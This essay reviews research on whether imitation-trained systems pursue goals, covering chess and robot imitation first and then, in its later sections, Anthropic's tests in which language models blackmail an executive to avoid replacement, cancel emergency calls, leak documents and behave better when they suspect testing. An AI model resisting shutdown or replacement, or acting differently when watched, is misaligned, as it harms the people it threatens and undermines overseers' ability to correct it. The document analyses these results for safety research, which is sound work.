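In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take a single computer about 24 years.

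The largest network has 270 million weights. It reads a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. An ordinary program then plays the legal move with the highest prediction, without looking ahead at the opponent's replies. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2713 against programs. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have relied much on memorized positions.

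A chess network only predicts how good each move is, so the preference for winning comes partly from the program that plays the move with the highest prediction. If an opponent stops one attack, the network rates the moves in the new position and the program may well start another, which looks like pursuing a fixed end by varying means. If somebody changed the program to play the move with the lowest prediction, it would lose its games using the same network.

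Ruoss and colleagues also trained a stricter imitator, which learned only to predict the move that Stockfish rated best, a method called *behaviour cloning*. It learned to play chess, but when they trained small networks of both kinds on the same number of examples, the cloning network's rating was about 250 points lower, so it would score only about one point in five against the other. They suspect this is because a chosen move contains less information than an estimate of how good a move is.

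Chess networks have since become better at playing without search. Ruoss and colleagues note that ChessFormer, a transformer that Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team adapted to chess, outperforms their own networks of similar size and needs less computation.

Unfamiliar positions are harder for the networks. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the aim and nearly all the rules stay the same. The rating of the smallest of the three main networks dropped from 2054 to 1539 in this variant.

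### Won games that the network fails to finish

The network sometimes reaches a completely winning position and then draws or loses. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves until mate. The researchers converted all these outputs to a 100% chance of winning, so a move that mates in three got the same label as a move that mates in five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and then switch back.

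Even perfect estimates would not solve this problem. A player with an extra queen can shuffle it back and forth while the position stays winning. The estimate measures whether the game can still be won, so it doesn't rise as the win gets closer. But delaying the win adds risk. If each extra move carried a hypothetical 1% chance of a serious mistake, 50 extra moves would carry a 39% chance of at least one.

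Ruoss and colleagues fixed this outside the network. If the network predicts a win chance above 99% for each of its five best moves, and Stockfish also evaluates them all above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. Some of the system's persistence in won games therefore comes from Stockfish's search. The Sokoban network, by contrast, carries a plan from one move to the next in its own memory.

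Robots can have the same problem. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. One task was to pick up a radio, switch it on and put it back. The camera images from picking it up and putting it back were nearly identical, and the network confused the two stages. The team added a component that estimates the current stage, takes a vote over its last three estimates and feeds the result back to the network. This memory keeps the robot working on the current stage.

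### Why copied behaviour drifts off course

Most robot imitation starts with recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, and these usually show the task going well. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a robot that misses its grasp may carry on with the usual transport motion while holding nothing. In the demonstrations, the object was in the gripper whenever the gripper closed, so the rules "lift after closing the gripper" and "lift once you are holding the object" fit the recordings equally well. The two rules lead to different actions only after a miss.

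Small errors can therefore have large consequences. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. In the situations the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is at most

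ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these labels along with the earlier data. This cycle repeats many times. If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, then the policy's expected extra loss is at most about uTε, which grows only linearly with the number of steps T.

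With ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the bound for a task of 100 steps is about 5 under plain imitation and 0.5 under DAgger. For 1,000 steps, the bounds are about 500 and 5. This improvement requires that the learner can fit the expert's labels across all the situations it has collected, and that mistakes are easy to undo. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, which makes the DAgger bound quadratic in T again.

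These are worst cases, and plain imitation can do better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that plain imitation's error can also grow linearly if, among other conditions, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly.

A robot policy can score almost perfectly from the normal start and still recover poorly when a run goes wrong. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots from the middle of runs that had gone wrong. One policy completed 98.83% of tasks from the normal start but only 48.00% from these situations, and the best of the six policies completed 64.40%. The test included only situations from which a group of reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, so these figures don't measure how often robots recover in ordinary use.

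### Training on recoveries

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people watch a two-armed robot and take over when it was about to fail. The operator first moved the robot back to a familiar position, then completed the current part of the task, and the episode ended. The researchers added these interventions to the training data and kept the same imitation objective. The robot learned only to predict the operators' actions, including those that undid progress.

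Going back helps because returning to a familiar position takes less precision than, say, getting a hanger into a shirt collar, and it gives the robot another attempt at something it has practised. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, three attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. For this to work, the network only has to reverse when things look wrong and move forward when they look familiar. It doesn't have to represent a hung shirt as the goal.

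With about five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt successfully in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system with different hardware had reached 75% with roughly 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. On the same robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much human data as full demonstrations. It also did better than interventions in which operators mostly pushed the task forward without going back. However, the data limits counted only what people had collected. The robot also trained on its own fully successful runs, so the comparison with full demonstrations did not hold the total amount of data equal.

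Later policies in the study made more recoveries and succeeded more often. The extra recoveries may have caused the higher success rate, but those policies had also trained on more data of every kind.

### Adding or withholding recoveries

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested real robots on four tabletop tasks, starting either normally or from a failure the researchers had set up. Every policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations. Some also trained on robot recoveries, or on recordings of people doing the tasks with their own hands. The table shows success rates over 80 trials from each kind of start.

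| Data added to 50 robot successes | Normal start | Failure start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Policies trained without any recoveries in their data never recovered, even with 300 extra successes. Policies did recover when 50 robot recoveries were added, but the researchers did not run the matching test with 50 extra robot successes. The last two rows compare equal numbers of episodes, and human recoveries led to only five more successes in 80 trials, which could easily be chance. A training method that extracted the timing and size of the corrections from the human recoveries raised the last figure to 85.0%.

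*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) reports the more direct comparison, in which two copies of a policy received equal training on equal amounts of extra robot data. One copy got ordinary successes, and the other got corrections that started from the original policy's failures. On two real tasks, the copy trained on corrections had a success rate 7.0 percentage points higher on average, but with 100 trials per policy, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. All the trials also began from normal starts, where some runs never need a recovery, so the effect should be smaller than in Ge and colleagues' failure tests.

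Zhang recorded 88 successes in 100 simulated runs after training on recoveries and 78 after further training on the original data. He matched the number of training steps but not the amount of data.

Operators also differ in how often they retry. According to *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), two better operators regrasped a nut in 2% of their demonstrations of a simulated task, while two worse ones did so in 18% and 20%. The worse operators presumably didn't want the nut in place more than the better ones did. With equal amounts of data, policies that apparently learned from better operators alone regrasped in 12% of episodes, and those that learned from an even mixture did so in 19%, but the share of episodes in which the robot lost its grip and then regrasped stayed at 4%. Some of the additional regrasps may have corrected a poor grip, but others may be hesitations that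 the robot copied.

### Copied responses or an inferred goal

The robot may have learned a separate response to each kind of failure, which would explain these results. But the best way to predict a goal-directed expert may be to infer her goal. An expert who handles thousands of different mishaps takes thousands of different detours, and "she wants the shirt on the rail" summarises them far more briefly than a list. The taxi network, for instance, learned its goal compass from next-step prediction alone. If a robot's network uses the expert's inferred goal to predict her next action, and the robot carries out that prediction, then the goal steers the robot. Its reroutes would be genuinely goal-directed for as long as the network used that goal. The same argument applies to characters imitated from text.

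This argument is strongest when the demonstrations are varied. If they show only successes, the training objective doesn't favor "lift once you are holding the object" over "lift after closing the gripper". Demonstrations of recovery favor the first rule, because they include cases where the gripper closed on nothing and the expert opened it again. They support both accounts, since they teach the robot a new response and also contain the evidence it would need to infer the goal. We therefore can't tell which of these happened from the jump from 0% to 52.5% in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

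A good predictor would also copy the expert's limits. If an expert always gives up after three attempts, a network that predicts her perfectly will too. So even if imitation installs a goal, it may also install the expert's habits of stopping, and the robot's persistence would come from both.

### Failures absent from the demonstrations

One way to separate the two accounts is to cause a failure that no expert recovers from in the training data. A robot that has only copied responses should have no suitable response, while one that has inferred the goal might combine movements it already knows into a new recovery.

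The BEHAVIOR Challenge came close to running this test. When an operator failed a step while recording the demonstrations, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the data contained no recoveries. The winning team found that networks trained on a single task never recovered from a failure. The same architecture trained on all 50 tasks did recover, for example by picking up fallen objects. In rare cases it also reopened the gripper after closing it on nothing, but this hardly improved the scores.

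This is the best evidence here that imitation can produce recoveries that nobody demonstrated as recoveries. It is weaker evidence that the network inferred a goal, because some of the other 49 tasks may have involved picking things up from the floor. If so, the network had already seen the right response in another task.

The team's most effective remedy for failed grasps was a handwritten rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the demonstrations. This more than doubled the score on 13 tasks, although the test had only 39 episodes. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a controller that moves the arm back after a predicted failure and lets an unchanged policy try again. The controller reduced failures by 19% to 48% on long simulated tasks. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned would have to switch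 such programs off.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that a team in the 2026 contest raised success on the radio task from about 50% to between 60% and 75% by adding scripted recoveries to its training data. As the main training run went on, however, the ordinary policy closed most of the gap without them. It may have learned to recover from mistakes, or it may just have made fewer of them, and the success rate on whole tasks doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

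A cleaner experiment would withhold one type of failure at a time. Li and colleagues already sort their situations by what went wrong, such as a lost grasp or the wrong object. Researchers could train a robot on recoveries from every type except one, then compare it on that type with a robot given the same amount of additional ordinary data. They would first have to check that the robot can make the necessary movements, since poor performance might otherwise show only a lack of skill. If practice with dropped objects helped the robot put down a wrong object and fetch the right one, a list of separate responses would be a poor explanation of its behavior. Ge and colleagues tested only failures related to those in their training data.

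### Changes in what is worth achieving

The other way is to make the goal worthless and see whether the behaviour stops. Psychologists do this with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They make the food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach, then return the lever. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less, while one that was pressing from habit should carry on.

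The BEHAVIOR robots are an accidental example of the reverse. Their demonstrations often ended with the operator doing nothing, presumably because the job was done. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* lists stopping too early among the robots' common errors and attributes it partly to those idle endings. In such cases, the goal was still worth pursuing, but the robot copied the operator's stopping without the reason for it. This is evidence that the robots were copying responses rather than pursuing a goal, at least in the last part of a task.

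The rats' test can't be used on the chess network because the network's input can't represent, for instance, that a draw would now be enough to win the tournament. Changing the program that picks the moves would alter the play, but wouldn't show whether the network had a goal.

The experiment could use a robot that handles cups. In the demonstrations, experts pick up any intact cup they drop and leave cracked cups alone, but no cup cracks when it falls. The researchers then make the robot drop a cup that visibly cracks. The robot will reach for the cup if it has copied "pick up whatever you drop", and leave it if it has inferred that the expert wants usable cups. But it might also leave the cup because it has copied "ignore cracked cups" as a separate response, so the researchers would also have to make the cup unwanted in other ways, such as filling the last place on the tray or changing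 the instruction while the cup is falling. If the robot stops retrieving the cup in all these cases, and retrieves it again when cups are wanted, then its retries depend on the goal they serve.

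## Language models playing an AI that resists replacement

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published tests in which a model handles email for a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it. It also learns that the person in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. These threats could come from a goal of self-preservation, but they could also be copied from the models' training data, which includes a great many stories in which an AI fights to survive.

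### The staged tests

The first test appeared in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) described how the model threatened engineers who it believed were planning to shut it down. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to PC Gamer, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and more often when emails in the test implied that its replacement had different values.

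A month later, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In the main scene, the model oversees a company's email and has an assigned goal, which in some experiments is to serve American interests. It reads that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that its successor will have different aims. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude told Johnson that his wife and the board would hear about his affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

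The researchers had deliberately removed the model's other options. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes their explanation that models tended to use ethical means when these could work, and harmful ones when nothing else would achieve the goal. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. It also ran a deadlier scenario, in which the executive is trapped in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic described this setup as "extremely contrived".

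### Goals, threats and belief in the scene

Either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction clashed with their assigned goal, even when nobody planned to replace them. In another version, some models chose blackmail even though they had learned that their successor would have the same goal and do the job better. The written reasoning in some runs included the phrase "self-preservation is critical".

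Direct instructions helped only partly. In one comparison, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers told models not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to endanger people.

The blackmail rate varied even more with the models' apparent beliefs about the scene. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A system that wanted to survive and knew when people were watching would produce this pattern, but so would a system that continues stories, since an AI in a story usually behaves well once it has realised it is in a test. The comparison also can't establish that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written instead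 of assigning the belief. A run that was already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to include a statement that the scene was real.

### Why this looked like a persistent aim

Like James's wall, the tests block the model's ordinary ways of serving its goal, and it finds another. The harmful means can also vary. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife while posing as an automated security system, instead of threatening him. Models from competing developers behaved similarly, so a quirk of one company's training is a less likely explanation.

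However, James's frog had to search for the rim of the jar, whereas the emails made blackmail an obvious option for the model. The researchers acknowledged that their prompts placed the important facts side by side, and that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later, and a model that has learned from fiction might likewise use an affair because the text mentions one.

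The server-room scene had a control that partly addresses this. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the emergency call in more than 1% of runs when it had no reason to want the executive dead. Seven of the ten remaining models cancelled it in more than half of runs when they did have a reason, with rates as high as 94%, so they weren't just using every available tool. But a novelist would also give the AI a reason to kill, so the control shows that the act depended on a motive without showing whether the motive belonged to the model or to a character.

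That leaves at least three explanations. The model may have a standing drive to keep existing. It may protect itself only because it needs to keep running to achieve its assigned goal, the kind of instrumental self-preservation that *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses. Or it may be continuing a familiar story about an AI that is about to be switched off.

The version in which the successor has the same goal is the best evidence against the instrumental explanation, because the successor would keep pursuing that goal after the replacement. Even there, some runs included doubts about the successor's true intentions, which would be a reason to resist replacement for the sake of the goal. By contrast, a sample of blackmail reasoning that Anthropic later published is purely instrumental. It starts from the "primary goal of serving American interests" and includes the point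 that decommissioning would end the model's ability to serve them.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined these tests in a review of 19 studies. They rated self-preservation in AI systems "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has significant limitations. They think role-playing and plain instruction-following remain possible explanations, and that a scene in which harm is the only way to preserve the goal may elicit problem-solving more than a wish to survive. They also note that none of these studies tested less obvious forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources well before any threat appears.

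### The persona selection model

The story explanation is older than the blackmail tests. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model learns to model the agents who produced its training text, and that a prompt selects one of them. That year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can produce many characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation is playing a role, and that much of its apparent goal-directedness comes from this role-play.

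In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit all three and develop the idea in more detail. During *pretraining*, a network learns to predict text and so becomes able to produce a huge range of personas. During *post-training*, developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the network's model of one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

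The account treats the network's output as a mixture over possible characters. In simplified form,

P(blackmail | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(blackmail | character, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the characters that the prompt might be about. Suppose a prompt makes it 60% likely that the AI in the scene is a ruthless one, which would blackmail Johnson 90% of the time, and 40% likely that it is a loyal assistant, which would do so 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The blackmail rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%. If a small change to the prompt reduces the ruthless character's share to 20%, the rate falls to 22%, although neither character has changed.

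Training examples also change which characters a model is likely to play. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who slips security holes into someone's code may well be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more likely everywhere. If the user's prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change in behaviour doesn't occur.

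This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Most people who write insecure code are just careless, so the same theory could also have explained a careless model with good intentions. Its firmer prediction is that training on insecure code should increase malice at least somewhat, as long as malicious characters write such code more often than others do.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep the goal hidden, then gave the user a harmless answer. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the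 network apparently completed the sentence with the most famous secret goal for an AI.

The researchers had written half of the confession, so it isn't evidence that Claude had a secret goal. As the example shows, a model can write fluently about a hidden aim, and the need to protect it, when the aim comes from a literary cliché. The strategic-sounding reasoning in the blackmail tests is therefore weak evidence of a persistent drive.

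Evidence from inside the networks also supports this. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls the misbehaviour produced by training on bad examples, and that is also active when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find such reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

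### Changing what the model learns about AI

If the blackmail comes from a learned expectation about how AIs behave, training that changes the expectation should reduce the blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports several experiments of this kind. It started from two hypotheses, that post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the behaviour came from the pretrained network and post-training had failed to discourage it. A longer technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, adds the possibility that training for other abilities had generalised badly. Both accounts favour the pretrained network as the main source. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it hardly covered situations like a model acting alone in an email account.

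To compare the hypotheses, the company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. If the safety training had been rewarding misaligned behaviour, the rate of that behaviour should have risen, but it fell slightly and soon levelled off. This is fair evidence against accidental rewards in the safety data, but much weaker evidence about the rest of post-training, because the scaled-down run focused on alignment data. Rewards for finishing difficult tasks by any available means could still have contributed undetected.

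Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scene where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The misalignment rate was quite high when the AI was called Claude and much higher when it had a randomly chosen name. They conclude that the model partly detaches from its safety-trained character and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. The Anthropic blackmail study may have encouraged this, since GPT-4.5's reasoning in the server-room scene refers to the AI as "Alex".

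The next experiments added training. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenes where an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI refused to use such means. They then averaged the model's misalignment rate over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misalignment rate |
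|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that include reasoning about ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The plain examples helped surprisingly little, even though they closely matched the tests and all showed the right behaviour. The persona selection model offers an explanation. An AI that ignores a chance to commit blackmail could be principled, timid or inattentive, so the example is weak evidence of its character. An AI that explains why blackmail would be wrong is more likely to be principled, and a principled character also behaves well in other situations.

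The advice data are the best evidence that something general changed. In those conversations the user has the dilemma, and the AI neither uses tools nor faces replacement. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenes like the tests. The last row shows advice that skipped the rewriting step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. So the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and its ethical subject alone does not explain the effect.

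Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the network's expectations about AIs more directly. After pretraining and before teaching the network to chat, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. In the largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written around blackmail or the other tests, and many dealt with ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories without the constitutional documents also reduced misalignment. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

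Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, compared with up to 96% for earlier models. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence of a general change in behaviour, because Anthropic had trained both on scenes like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5 and its successors were not trained on such scenes, so their zeros are better evidence. But the scenario had been public since June 2025, and a model trained on descriptions of the test may recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their own experiments on models pretrained before the scenario's publication, partly to avoid this problem.

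### Removing the suspected cause

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's view that the main source of the misbehaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments above don't establish this, because stories about kind AIs might improve a model whatever had made it misbehave. They could overwrite a habit that came from rewards, or teach a new reason for restraint while leaving the old expectation in place.

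A more direct test is to remove the suspected cause from the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this by training small language models, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds, which together made up about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

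The researchers then gave each model questions in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, would help with many different goals. They generated the synthetic documents from one set of questions and held back a second set to test whether the effects carried over to new questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

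| Training text | Questions used for the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which is the best evidence here that such text contributes to misalignment. It is weaker evidence that text about evil AIs in particular is responsible, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI. Adding examples of bad AIs had a small effect on the questions those examples were based on and none on the others. Picking at random would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time, so even the model with the added examples had no overall preference for them. These small models also only chose between written options, rather than working through a company's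 inbox.

After post-training, the model trained on additional examples of good AIs still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. But the model trained on additional examples of bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has clearly learned to represent. If so, stories about bad AIs could teach a model to misbehave and also make that behaviour easier to remove.

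These experiments make it likely that text about AI influences how a model plays an AI under threat. They don't show how much of Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate came from that text. Nobody has published a version of Opus 4 trained without it, and tracing the behaviour to particular documents would take other methods. An easier experiment would be to keep the emails but replace the AI with a human office manager who is about to lose her job. If models had her resort to blackmail just as often, stories about desperate people or ordinary goal pursuit would explain the behaviour better than stories about AI.

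### A character with a real email account

Suppose the story explanation is entirely right, and the network produces blackmail because the AI in such a story would. If the email account is real, a real person still receives the threat. The character in the network's output reads the situation, chooses a way to achieve its end and carries it out with working tools. If Johnson blocked one message, the character would presumably try another. It is hard to see why it should matter to Johnson whether the character's goal is "real".

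The comparison with an actor makes the objection stronger. An actor who plays a murderer uses a fake knife, goes home after the show and would stop if a colleague were really hurt, because his own purposes limit what he does in character. A language model that only simulates characters has no purposes of its own, so nothing in it will stop the performance when the harm is real. Marks and colleagues accept much of this. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network that produces it.

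Where the goal came from doesn't weaken the objection either. A person may become ambitious by reading novels about ambitious people, and her ambition is still her own.

If a goal belongs to a character that a model is playing, it lasts only as long as the model plays that character. There is evidence that the prompt can easily change what a model protects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model compares two AI systems twice, with the same performance figures each time. The prompt casts the model as the system already in use in one version and as the proposed replacement in the other. Models often recommended keeping the existing system when they were playing it and replacing it when they were playing the newcomer, especially when the two performed almost equally well. The weights were the same in both versions, so what the model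 protected depended on its assigned role.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed the role through training. They trained copies of each of five language models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One copy learned that it was its weights, another that it was the process now running, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or judgements about what should happen. The researchers then asked each model to approve or reject a plan to end one of these things while keeping the others.

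Copies that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for copies that identified with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes mostly stayed the same or fell. The copies also adjusted sensibly to circumstances. Those that identified with their weights accepted shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical deployment would take over, but in only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated system.

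This result supports both sides. The models applied an idea about themselves to decisions that nobody had demonstrated to them, and resisted or gave way depending on whether the thing they identified with would survive. A system with a goal behaves this way, at least in one-off hypothetical choices. But a small amount of training on plain statements changed the goal, which would be odd if the original models had a deep and fixed drive to survive.

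Whether the blackmail tests are false positives depends on what people take them to show. Within a run, the system pursues a goal in the sense that matters for safety, and calling it a performance doesn't make it less dangerous. But the tests are poor evidence that Claude Opus 4 had a wish to survive that persisted across conversations. Behaviour varied greatly with the name, the instructions and how real the scene appeared, and a persistent wish should be less sensitive to such changes.

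This conclusion is only partly reassuring, because the Assistant appears in nearly every conversation people have with these products. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls it a privileged persona, in contrast to a fleeting role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some post-trained models can pick out their own writing from a sentence or two, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. If a developer's training gave the Assistant a wish to survive, the wish would return in every new conversation and so persist for most practical purposes, even though the network could also play characters who lacked it.

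### Agency outside the character

All of this assumes that the character is the only thing in the network with goals. Marks and colleagues treat that as an open question and describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator, and all the agency belongs to the characters it simulates. On the opposite view, named after the shoggoth, a monster in horror fiction, the network is itself an alien agent that is only playing the Assistant and could stop.

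An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. If a developer trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch characters whenever the user seemed bored. It would then keep users talking in various ways, even though none of its characters wanted to. Deception could arise in the same way. If the network switched to a character who knows nothing after 2020 whenever someone asked about the 2024 Olympics, it would withhold information it contains, even though no character would be lying.

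The Assistant's behavior could also be driven by a plot rather than by the character's own goals. If the network is generating a story about a helpful AI that gradually becomes corrupt, the Assistant may behave well, with no plan to change, until the plot requires it to behave badly. Studying the character's goals before then would not reveal the coming change. This possibility is especially relevant to the blackmail tests, where the emails build towards a dramatic climax.

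One experiment hints that a model's preferences can affect more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a message from a user who promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks based on the result. In one example, heads means a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variations, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The underlying pretrained model typically gave each result about a 50% probability.

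The Assistant's preferences affected the outcome even though the Assistant was not speaking. That counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, on which the post-trained network is a pure predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a hidden agent. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or post-training may have taught the network to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Outside dialogues, post-trained models otherwise tend to continue text much as pretrained ones do, which Marks and colleagues take as evidence against the strong shoggoth view.

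Marks and colleagues expect personas to account for most of the agency in current models because reusing a learned character is an easy way for training to produce a good assistant. But networks can also acquire goal-directed behaviour from rewards alone. The Sokoban network learned to plan without training on text, so its goal could not have come from a learned character. The more developers train language models on rewards for completing tasks, the more opportunity the models have to acquire goals that don't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training expanded greatly, but this is an impression from working with the models, and they are unsure whether the account will remain as useful.

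## Goals held in the prompt: shutdown tests and long trading tasks

Most of what a language-model agent works towards has a simpler source than a persona or a reward: somebody typed it into the prompt. At every step the model reads the same instructions again, followed by a growing record of what it has done so far. If p is the text of the instructions and h_t is the record up to step t, the model's next action a_t comes from a probability distribution

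π(a_t | p, h_t),

in which only h_t changes from step to step. When a tool fails, the error message goes into h_t. The task is still there in p, so the most probable next action is often another way of doing the same task. The end stays fixed because the text stays fixed, and the weights don't have to store it.

A record of thirty oil share purchases also suggests a goal, about as clearly as an instruction to buy them does. An agent that sticks to its task may therefore be following its instructions or continuing its past behaviour, and the two are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same actions.

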